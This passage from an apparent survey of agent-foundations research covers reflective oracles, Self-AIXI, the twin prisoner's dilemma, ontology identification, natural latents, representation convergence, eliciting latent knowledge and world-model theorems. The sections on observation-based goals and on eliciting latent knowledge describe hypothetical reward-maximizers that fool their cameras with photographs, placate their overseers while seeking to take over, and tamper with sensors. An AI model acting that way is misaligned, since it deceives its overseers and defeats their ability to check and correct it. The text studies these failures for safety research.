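Leike and colleagues return to Matching Pennies to show that Bayesian players can fail when they don't know the game. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round against the other's fixed pattern, the first by always playing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads.

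Neither player tries, because each began with a strong belief that departing from its pattern would bring a reward of 0 forever. Such a prior still gives the true environment a positive probability. But the players never depart from their patterns, so, like the agent that always turns left, they never find out they are wrong.

Thompson sampling solves this because its random choice of hypotheses leads the agent to explore. The resulting equilibrium is weaker than one between players who know each other's strategies, because they may still respond badly to situations that never arise. The theorem also compares each player with the best it could still do from its current position. A player that explores by destroying its only source of reward counts as optimal afterwards, because no better option is left.

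Since some reflective oracles are limit-computable, the strategies in this result are too. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to games with any finite number of actions. Reflective AIXI is in this respect easier to compute than AIXI, whose exact choices are not limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a reason to take reflective AIXI seriously as a way of approximating AIXI.

#### Learning part of a pattern

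The same construction helps with pure prediction. Solomonoff's unnormalized predictor, like joint AIXI, can fail to learn that every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows why a predictor ξ with a reflective oracle succeeds.

Programs in ξ's hypothesis class can use ξ's own forecasts. One of these hypotheses follows the rule on even bits and copies ξ on odd ones. Its log loss on the even bits is zero, while on the odd bits it loses exactly as much as ξ does. Since ξ's total loss can exceed that of any hypothesis only by a fixed amount, the odd bits cancel and leave

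$$\sum_{t\ \text{even}}\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\;\le\;K+C$$

where x_t is the bit that appears at step t, K is the length of the shortest program that describes the hypothesis in terms of ξ's forecasts, and C is a constant. However irregular the odd bits are, the loss on the even bits stays below this limit.

Kusum proves a similar result for models that give only a range of probabilities. If a model correctly states that certain bits are 1 with a probability between 55 and 65 per cent, ξ's forecasts for those bits will approach that range, regardless of what determines the other bits. In the earlier infra-Bayesian example, an ordinary Bayesian gave up a correct belief about even bits because the same hypothesis predicted the odd bits badly. Here a hypothesis doesn't need its own prediction for the other bits, since it can use ξ's forecast.

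### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI plans all its future actions, whereas Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts them. Self-AIXI has one set of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own policy. At each step, it takes the action that would be best if it then behaved as it predicts. It uses each choice as evidence about how it will choose later.

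Self-AIXI could choose wrongly at a fork where the left road gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and the right road leads to a lever that gives a reward of 1. AIXI turns right because it plans to pull the lever. If Self-AIXI thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it will pull the lever, it values the right road at 0.2 and turns left. It would pull the lever if it got there, but as long as it keeps turning left, it never sees itself do so.

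Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. They assumed, among other things, that Self-AIXI's hypotheses about itself include its actual policy, but did not prove that any suitable class of policies has this property. Wyeth and colleagues, and independently Meulemans and colleagues, used reflective oracles to construct such a class. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) call other assumptions in the original proof ad hoc. They prove that a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour. Random exploration would also eventually take the agent at the fork to the lever.

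Kim and Lee's main result concerns their agent AIQI, which has no explicit model of its environment. AIQI predicts how much reward will follow each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, without simulating the environment or planning. It still needs a grain of truth, because its future reward depends on its future actions, and those depend on the predictor it is using. Kim and Lee also use a reflective oracle to meet this condition. An agent therefore can't avoid the problem of self-reference just by doing without an explicit world model.

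### A prior over universes that contain the agent

Because Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, its own choices don't tell it anything about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues join the two in a framework called embedded universal predictive intelligence. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a single probability distribution over the agent's actions and everything it observes. If the agent considers an action a after a history h, it expects the percept e with probability

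$$\rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a)$$

Here λ is a universe, and w(λ | h, a) is its weight given the history and the action. As in joint AIXI, the action under consideration is evidence about the world.

Joint AIXI's own behaviour falls outside its hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles. They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that it exists. It is a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use.

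#### Why a simplicity prior favours similar agents

The framework gives simpler universes more weight. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing two unrelated agents of this size takes 2,000 bits, but if the second is a copy of the first, describing both might take only 1,020. If the universes are otherwise equally complex, the one with copies starts with 2^980 times the weight of the other.

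Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, including any other agents there. They conclude that the reasoning "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations" follows from Occam's razor. This reasoning is therefore a consequence of the prior, and whether it improves predictions in a given world depends on whether the agents there really are alike. One of their examples of similar agents is AI systems built from the same base model.

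#### Embedded equilibria

Because these agents treat their own choices as evidence about others, they may not settle on a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to those of others. They prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. They propose a stronger concept, the embedded equilibrium, as the counterpart to a Nash equilibrium. In it, the agents respond to the similarities that actually exist between them. Convergence to an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions.

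The word "subjective" matters because agents may never correct a false belief about an action they avoid, as happened in Matching Pennies. For example, two agents might cooperate because each wrongly believes that the other would match a defection.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The clearest case of disagreement with classical game theory is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. They choose at the same time and can't communicate. The payoffs to each might be:

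| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $5 | $1 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. The agent's choice has no effect on its twin's, so suppose the twin cooperates with some fixed probability q. Cooperating earns 3q dollars on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q dollars more, whatever q is. The philosopher David Lewis drew this conclusion about twins in 1979, and mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents use causal decision theory, so two of them would defect and get $1 each.

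Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Let s be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent. Given that the agent cooperates, it expects 3s dollars. Given that it defects, it expects s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s. Cooperating is better if

$$3s>5-4s,\qquad\text{that is, } s>\tfrac57\approx 0.71$$

For exact copies, s is 1, so the agent compares $3 with $1 and cooperates.

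The agent doesn't need to be certain that it faces a twin. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent probability to a universe with a twin and 40 per cent to one in which the opponent flips a fair coin, and that its own choice doesn't make either universe more likely. Then s is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. Cooperating is worth $2.40 and defecting $1.80. If the probability of a twin is only 40 per cent, s falls to 0.7, and defecting is slightly better.

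A causal decision theorist can accept all these probabilities and still object that the agent is choosing the action that would be good news, not the one that causes the best result. Whatever the twin does, the agent would have made more money by defecting. The objection is most persuasive when a correlation has nothing to do with how the agent reasons, as with joint AIXI's lever. An evidential decision theorist can reply that cooperators who meet their twins reliably leave with $3, while defectors leave with $1.

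Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential view is the rational one for embedded agents. They build it into their framework because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support the calculations about interventions that causal decision theory requires. The first reason will not persuade someone who thinks defecting is correct. The second is about which theory better describes current systems, not how an agent should choose.

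Being part of the world it models doesn't determine whether an agent cooperates either. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents are embedded in this way too, yet they defect. An agent could use Meulemans and colleagues' prior over universes but update its weights only on percepts, never on the action it is considering, which would give it a causal decision theory with the same hypotheses. The twins cooperate because of the rule that turns predictions into choices, and a realistic world model is compatible with either rule.

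### What unlimited computation leaves out

All these agents need unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter, who think highly of reflective AIXI, call this its most serious limitation. They add that it is unclear how such an agent would approach self-improvement. A faster processor has no obvious value to an agent that already computes everything the oracle allows.

Reflective oracles address only some of the differences between an embedded agent and AIXI. A reflective agent can consider a world that contains agents as powerful as itself, but only because that world also has access to the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that a machine with the oracle can compute the laws of physics. No agent in such a world has to limit its computation, as an agent in the Heating Up game must. Logical inductors compute each day's forecasts in finite time and can handle programs that read those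 forecasts, but the theory doesn't by itself include a rule for choosing actions.

Fallenstein and colleagues defend the idealization as a way to find out which features of real agents come from limited computing power and which come from being part of the world. The twin prisoner's dilemma comes from being part of the world, since it would remain however fast the twins could think. The idealization is less helpful for understanding how real agents would come to agree. The theorems assume that all players consult one oracle, but two agents that approximate it by Leike and colleagues' procedure may stop at different stages and end up with different tables. A larger agent and a smaller one could then act on different predictions, each set consistent, and limit-computability gives no estimate of how long this could last.

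## Finding the objects of a goal inside a world model

A world model lets an agent predict the results of its actions, but it doesn't specify which results its designers want. In Orseau and Ring's definition of the best agent, the designers have to supply a separate function, u(h), that rates each possible history h of the world. If they want the agent to keep a town dry, u(h) has to identify the town in h. This is easy if the designers wrote the model themselves, but harder if the agent learned it from experience, because then no part of the model is labelled as the town.

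### Goals stated as observations

Designers can avoid this difficulty by defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations. AIXI's goal is defined this way, since its rewards arrive with its observations. As Peter de Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, the possible observations stay the same however much the agent's theory of the world changes, so the goal keeps its meaning.

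Soares objects that an agent with such a goal would pursue the wrong thing. In his example, an agent watches a video stream and is rewarded only when smiling human faces are on the screen. An agent that scores high on the Legg-Hutter measure would very likely put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. If cheering people up keeps smiles on the screen for 60 per cent of the day and a photograph keeps them there for 99 per cent, the agent is right that the photograph earns more reward, and a more accurate world model would only make it more certain of this.

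People could hand out the rewards themselves and penalize attempts at tampering. Soares expects this to work for a time, but once the agent learns that people control its rewards, it has a reason to placate them while it looks for a way to take over. Better sensors make deception harder but don't rule it out. The agent pursues the real goal only if that is the easiest way to produce the right inputs, and Soares thinks this is nearly impossible to guarantee. His argument is about extremely capable reward-maximizers, and a weaker system might never think of fooling its sensors.

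### The diamond example

Designers who care about the world itself therefore have to state the goal in terms of things in the world. Soares picks a goal that avoids any dispute about human values, which is to make as much diamond as possible. The agent's score is

$$\text{score}=\int N(t)\,dt$$

where N(t) is the number of carbon atoms at time t that have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms.

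The agent's model of the world is a program together with a record of actions and observations. One such program might keep a list of atoms, with the element and position of each, and a designer could count the diamond by searching the list. Another might divide space into tiny cells and store the contents of each. A third might store the whole state in a compressed form in which no part of memory corresponds to any single atom. All three could make the same predictions, but a counting rule written for the first would return nonsense on the others. Soares calls the general task ontology identification: finding, inside a world model, the things in terms of which a goal is stated. (An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing.)

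Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. But the goal's ontology won't match the real one exactly. If the model runs on quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic objects, just as water is not a basic object in a model made of atoms. Soares warns that the correspondence between atoms and parts of the model may be "convoluted and full of edge cases". For example, there is no exact instant at which a forming bond begins to exist. A jeweller never has to settle such cases, but an agent that maximizes N(t) has a reason to search for them, because some borderline arrangement of matter might count as diamond and be much easier to make. This would be the same problem as the photograph of smiling faces, but within the definition of the goal.

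### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

De Blanc studied a version of the problem in which designers understand the agent's first model and have stated the goal in its terms. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent can't plan until it resolves the crisis, because it can't tell how good any state of the new model is.

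His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. A matrix T^x gives the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of each observation in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

The method looks for a translation φ that turns each state s of the new model into a probability distribution over the old model's states. The new state is then worth the average of what those old states were worth:

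$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\varphi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second translation in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ even though it need not be an exact inverse. He wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. An agent should be able to take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get about the same answer as if it had used the new model throughout. The two models should also predict similar observations:

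$$\varphi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\varphi\approx T_1^x,\qquad A_0\,\varphi\approx A_1$$

The same must hold when the two models are swapped. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence and searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total divergence.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. The table shows the best result of ten runs, and its last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal.

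| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. This goal is unusually easy to translate, because each model has exactly one square where the agent sees the right end of the corridor, and matching the observations matches those squares. A goal stated as an observation, "see the right end", would have worked just as well. The other goal is a better test, because nothing the agent sees distinguishes old square 3 from old square 2. The method does give an answer, but it's unclear whether a designer who had wanted the agent on square 3 would be half satisfied with the middle of the longer corridor.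 De Blanc notes that even when the goal is the right end, the agent could conceivably stop one step short of it, since the corridor turned out longer than expected, though he thinks this stretches plausibility.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. It assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths. He wanted to get other people to work on the problem.

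The method also has two weaknesses in principle. First, it judges a translation by how well it preserves predictions, so it can lose distinctions that matter to the goal but barely affect prediction. If the agent's sensors seldom distinguish diamonds from good imitations, a translation that confuses the two will have a low total mismatch. Second, the method always returns an answer, even when the object of the goal doesn't exist, because every new state must correspond to some distribution over old ones. For example, eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. An agent that wanted as much phlogiston as possible would come out of its crisis with a definite new goal, and the only sign of trouble would be a poor fit between the two models.

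### Models at several levels

People seldom have crises of this kind when theories of physics change, because few of their goals are about atoms. A wooden table has nearly 10^27 atoms, far too many for any agent to track one by one. For most purposes, it is enough to know that the table is by the window. An agent smaller than its world therefore needs what Demski and Garrabrant call high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs.

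Such an agent will have several models of the same world and must decide when to switch between them. It might treat a table as a rigid object until someone wants to stand on it, and then consider the joints and the grain of the wood. Standard probability theory doesn't explain how to make this decision, or what to do when the models disagree. If the rigid model predicts that the table will hold and the detailed one predicts that a leg will snap, the agent may reasonably conclude that they disagree because the rigid model is only an approximation. But a conflict can also come from an error in either model. An engineer whose detailed calculation implies that an ordinary table can't support a plate should look for an error in the calculation.

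Demski and Garrabrant think it fair to say that everything people value exists only in high-level models. Physicists have revised their account of matter several times, but people who wanted to keep their tables still wanted the same thing. The temperature-controlling agent's goal would likewise be safer from revisions to physics if its designers had defined temperature by what thermometers and cold hands respond to, instead of by the movement of atoms.

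This protects a goal only against changes at the lower levels. Demski and Garrabrant also want to explain what happens to values when the high level itself changes. People who have spent their lives pleasing a rain god may come to believe that the god doesn't exist. Even with a better theory of the weather, they would still have to decide whether they had wanted rain, the company at the ceremonies, or something they can no longer have.

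### Natural latents

Designers can state a goal in terms of a high-level concept only if the agent's model contains that concept in some form. In general, this isn't guaranteed, because two models can make identical predictions and work quite differently inside, a point that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that certain concepts are an exception.

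Their theorem is about two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts by an unobserved quantity, or latent variable. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Her latent must meet two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{(mediation)}$$

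$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0\qquad\text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that the two parts are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. Redundancy therefore means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

The standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Measuring any sizeable chunk reveals the temperature, which satisfies the redundancy condition. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one chunk provide practically no information about those in a distant chunk, which satisfies the mediation condition. Real cases like this meet the conditions only approximately.

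#### Why Bob must have the concept too

Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, so once its value is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But Alice's latent can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities always agree only if both are constant. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of Bob's latent.

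The converse also holds, so Alice has no guarantee without redundancy. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂, and he can use X₂ for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in every case, it must be a function of each of X₁ and X₂ separately, which is what redundancy means.

The result tolerates small errors. If one latent mediates to within ε_med bits and either part determines another latent to within ε_red bits, the uncertainty about the second given the first is at most

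$$\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The second batch almost always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was, compared with a full bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

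#### Where the guarantee fails

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two weather stations agree about rain on 80 per cent of days, and every combination of reports sometimes occurs. Only a constant can be worked out with certainty from each report alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the stations usually agree. Alice's latent may be passing storm fronts, while Bob's is the first station's report, which he uses to predict the second's. Nobody could work out Alice's latent from Bob's.

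Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem establishes only that Bob's model contains the information. It doesn't limit how hard the information is to extract, so an agent with limited computing time might never extract it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents must still find out which words refer to which latents. The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into parts and on their predictions about those parts, which is a hard condition to meet when one is a person and the other is a machine that predicts far better than she does.

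The diamond goal is a mixed case. Any sizeable chip of a diamond shows how its atoms are arranged, so "this is diamond" looks like a natural latent over the chips. The number of atoms in the whole stone does not look like one, because a single chip gives no indication of how many others there are. A designer could perhaps rely on the agent's model to contain the concept of diamond, but would still need another way to count the atoms.

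Wentworth and Lorell also expect many kinds of learners to arrive at natural latents on their own. A natural latent is the least information that accounts for the connection between two parts of the world, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to store it. This expectation is an intuition that their theorems don't cover, but Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence from trained networks, including the work behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, which researchers have since tested more strictly.

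### Do trained models converge on the same concepts?

At each layer, a neural network represents its input as a long list of numbers. To compare a vision network with a language network, researchers give one a set of pictures and the other their captions, then check whether pictures with similar representations have captions with similar representations. The original evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis was that this match improves as models become more capable.

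Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can produce part of this trend. When representations have many numbers per item and the sample is small, some measures give high scores even to unrelated networks. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which is higher by chance when there are more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures and repeated the whole comparison many times. If T is the real score and c is a threshold that shuffled data seldom exceed, the corrected score is

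$$\max\left\{\frac{T-c}{1-c},\,0\right\}$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, for example.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. The table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's capability.

| What the measure compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities among all items at once (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
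| Overall shape of the representations (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Which ten items are nearest to each item | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models thus agree more about which items are neighbours, but there is little evidence that they agree more about the overall arrangement. They also don't agree on how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues named the weaker claim, that models increasingly agree about neighbours, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They caution that there is no true scale of similarity to check any of these scores against.

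You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the others are global and depend on them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it connects all 1,024 items with the shortest possible network of lines (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that two models share. On the same 204 pairs, this score also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the tree always includes the link between an item and its nearest neighbour, so the two measures partly count the same thing.

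Their result about distances is more informative. They gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length, and made this penalty stricter in steps. At the mildest setting, where a 10 per cent disagreement reduces a link's weight by about 9 per cent, the local score kept 85.6 per cent of its value and the global score 83.0 per cent. At a setting 100 times stricter, the scores kept 5.8 and 5.5 per cent. A stricter penalty was bound to lower the scores, but the tendency of more capable models to match better also faded at both scales. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

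Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such findings differ because they are based on different criteria for a match, and that these criteria can be ordered in one scheme. Their experiments on dozens of trained models suggest that the training method and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet.

Other results cast doubt on whether the models' similarities come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA similarity of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. Training made the models less alike, so much of the similarity must come from their common design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models. Related concepts formed clusters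 in three of them, but true synonyms did so in only one. Words on related topics often occur in the same texts, so this pattern suggests that the models mostly share the statistics of their training data.

Most of these tests use pictures and text, though *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the method to models that predict the effects of actions. Agreement about neighbours is of limited use for defining an agent's goal, because two models may both place a diamond near other gems and still disagree about whether a laboratory-grown stone or an unusual carbon crystal counts as a diamond. The goal of an agent that maximizes diamond depends on where that boundary lies, and the agent would look for cases near it.

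### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a model contains the right concept, its designers still need a way to read it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied this problem since 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record. A planner uses it to find actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras. The model might represent the tampering, since it affects what the cameras record later, but its predicted images would show nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train the model to report such facts.

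The obvious approach is to train a system to answer questions about the world, using cases in which people know the answer, but this may teach it to predict people's answers instead of reporting what the model represents. Suppose a camera films a diamond on a shelf, and the system is asked whether the diamond is there. It could translate what the model represents about the shelf, or it could predict what a person watching the recording would say. When people's answers are all correct, both methods fit the training data perfectly. The methods give different answers if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph in front of the lens, but people can't supply correct answers for cases that fool them. Astral Codex Ten points out that training then doesn't favor the truth over what the questioner believes. If some of the training answers contain human mistakes, predicting what people would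 say fits the data better.

Christiano and colleagues look for solutions through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. They improve the training data in a series of steps, but none of these resolves one counterexample, ontology identification. The model may represent the world in terms so unlike people's that no simple translation exists, while predicting a person's answers remains comparatively easy. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

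Natural latents offer limited help in the case of the thief. If the observables are the camera's images, a natural latent over them can be learned from any one image, but a good enough photograph hides the theft from all of them. The theorem would apply only if the theft left traces in several other parts of the world and people and the model made the same predictions about those parts.

ARC restricts the problem to "straightforward" questions, whose answers are unambiguous and known to the model. This excludes borderline cases of diamond, but the problem is still hard. ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies. At one stage of the competition, it had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. It also published several approaches that its report had not discussed, each with one or two counterexamples that it expected to defeat the approach.

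## What world models capable agents must have, and what trained ones do have

Designers can look for diamonds in an agent's world model only if the agent has one. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent machines do not need a world model because the world is its own best model. He thought a machine could keep sensing the world and reacting to it instead of storing a description. Many later model-free systems seem to support his view. They learn which actions work without any component built to predict the world, and some handle a wide range of tasks.

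Whether a model-free system might have a world model depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous", since people use it for learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of predictor. Some older arguments that competent agents must have a model work only because they require so little of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) proves much less than its supposed conclusion, that anything that controls a system must be a model of that system. The theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible follows a fixed rule from states to actions. Conant and Ashby count this rule as the model, even if it gives the same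 action in every state.

In decision theory, Leonard Savage proved that a person whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if she were maximizing expected utility according to some set of probabilities. Those probabilities may be wrong, so her consistency doesn't show that she has learned anything about the world. Two results from Google DeepMind show that certain kinds of agent must have learned something true about the world if they are competent enough.

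### Adapting to changes in the world

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it is to keep performing well when someone changes how that environment works. A causal model specifies which quantities influence which others and how strongly, and it predicts the results of interventions as well as the usual course of events.

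The barometer example shows how an agent's choices reveal its causal knowledge. Suppose an agent bets on whether there will be a storm and wins a dollar if it is right. An experimenter tells the agent that she will do one of two things. With probability q she will cause a storm, using an imaginary weather machine, and otherwise she will force the barometer's needle down and leave the weather alone. If p is the probability of a storm when she only moves the needle, the total probability of a storm is

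$$q+(1-q)\,p$$

An agent that bets optimally will switch to "storm" when this total passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. The experimenter can then repeat the test while forcing the needle up. If p is again 0.2, the needle has no effect on the weather, and the experimenter has learned this from the agent's bets alone.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this type, the best choices under all such mixtures determine the full causal model of everything that affects the outcome. The exceptions are finely tuned cases in which, for example, a variable changes how widely the payoffs vary but never their average. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best ones, an experimenter can recover a slightly wrong causal model, and for small losses its error grows in proportion to the loss. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct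 causal model can find approximately optimal choices after any of these changes.

The theorem requires the agent to cope with a very large set of interventions and to know which one has taken place. It also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as bets, diagnoses and classifications, so it does not apply to a robot that moves through a building.

### Pursuing many goals in one world

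Richens and colleagues extend the approach to agents whose actions change the world. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

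The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals, each of which must come true now, in the next step, or eventually. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent is competent at depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The only other assumption about the agent is that it doesn't randomize, so it may have any design and any training.

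#### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and can always close it and try again. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a choice of two tasks. In each, the robot presses a button and then pushes the door ten times. The red button's task requires the door to open at most r times, and the blue button's task requires it to open more than r times. The robot can't influence how many pushes succeed, so it should press the button for the more likely result.

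| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

As r increases, the robot switches from blue to red at 7. The experimenter can infer that the door opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time, since a perfect robot would switch at a different value of r if the probability were outside that range. With 100 pushes and a switch at 70, she could narrow the range to between 69.4 and 70.4 per cent. By asking similar questions about every state and action, she could reconstruct the whole environment.

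An imperfect robot gives less precise information. If its failure rate may be as high as 40 per cent, it could still press blue when r is 7, because a 38 per cent chance is more than 60 per cent of the best available chance. It could not press blue when r is 8. The experimenter therefore has to allow for a switch at either 7 or 8.

In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

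$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound is 0.1 for a perfect agent when P = 0.5 and the depth is 51. It rises to 0.14 if the agent's failure rate is 50 per cent, and falls to 0.01 for a perfect agent at a depth of 5,001. For any failure rate below 100 per cent, the bound approaches zero as the depth increases. Even an agent that falls far short of the best possible performance must therefore have an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same on very long goals.

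Rare events are an exception in practice. If an action leads to disaster once in 1,000 times, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.006, or six times the probability of disaster, so the agent could meet the standard without knowing whether the disaster is possible.

#### Why one-step goals need no model

The formula divides by zero at a depth of 1, where a goal must come true in the very next step. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no method could use an agent's choices on such goals to put a useful limit on any transition probability, even if the agent chooses perfectly. The agent only has to know which action gives it the best chance. For example, a robot that has to open a door at once will pull the better of two levers, whether the levers work 90 and 10 per cent of the time or 51 and 49 per cent.

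Longer goals are different because the number of successes over many attempts depends on the probabilities themselves. The door robot can't choose between "at most seven openings" and "more than seven" just by knowing that pushing works best.

#### A test with trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the agents. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth at which the agents performed well. This suggests that the method can work even when agents fail on some goals, though the test environment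 was very small.

### How much the theorem proves

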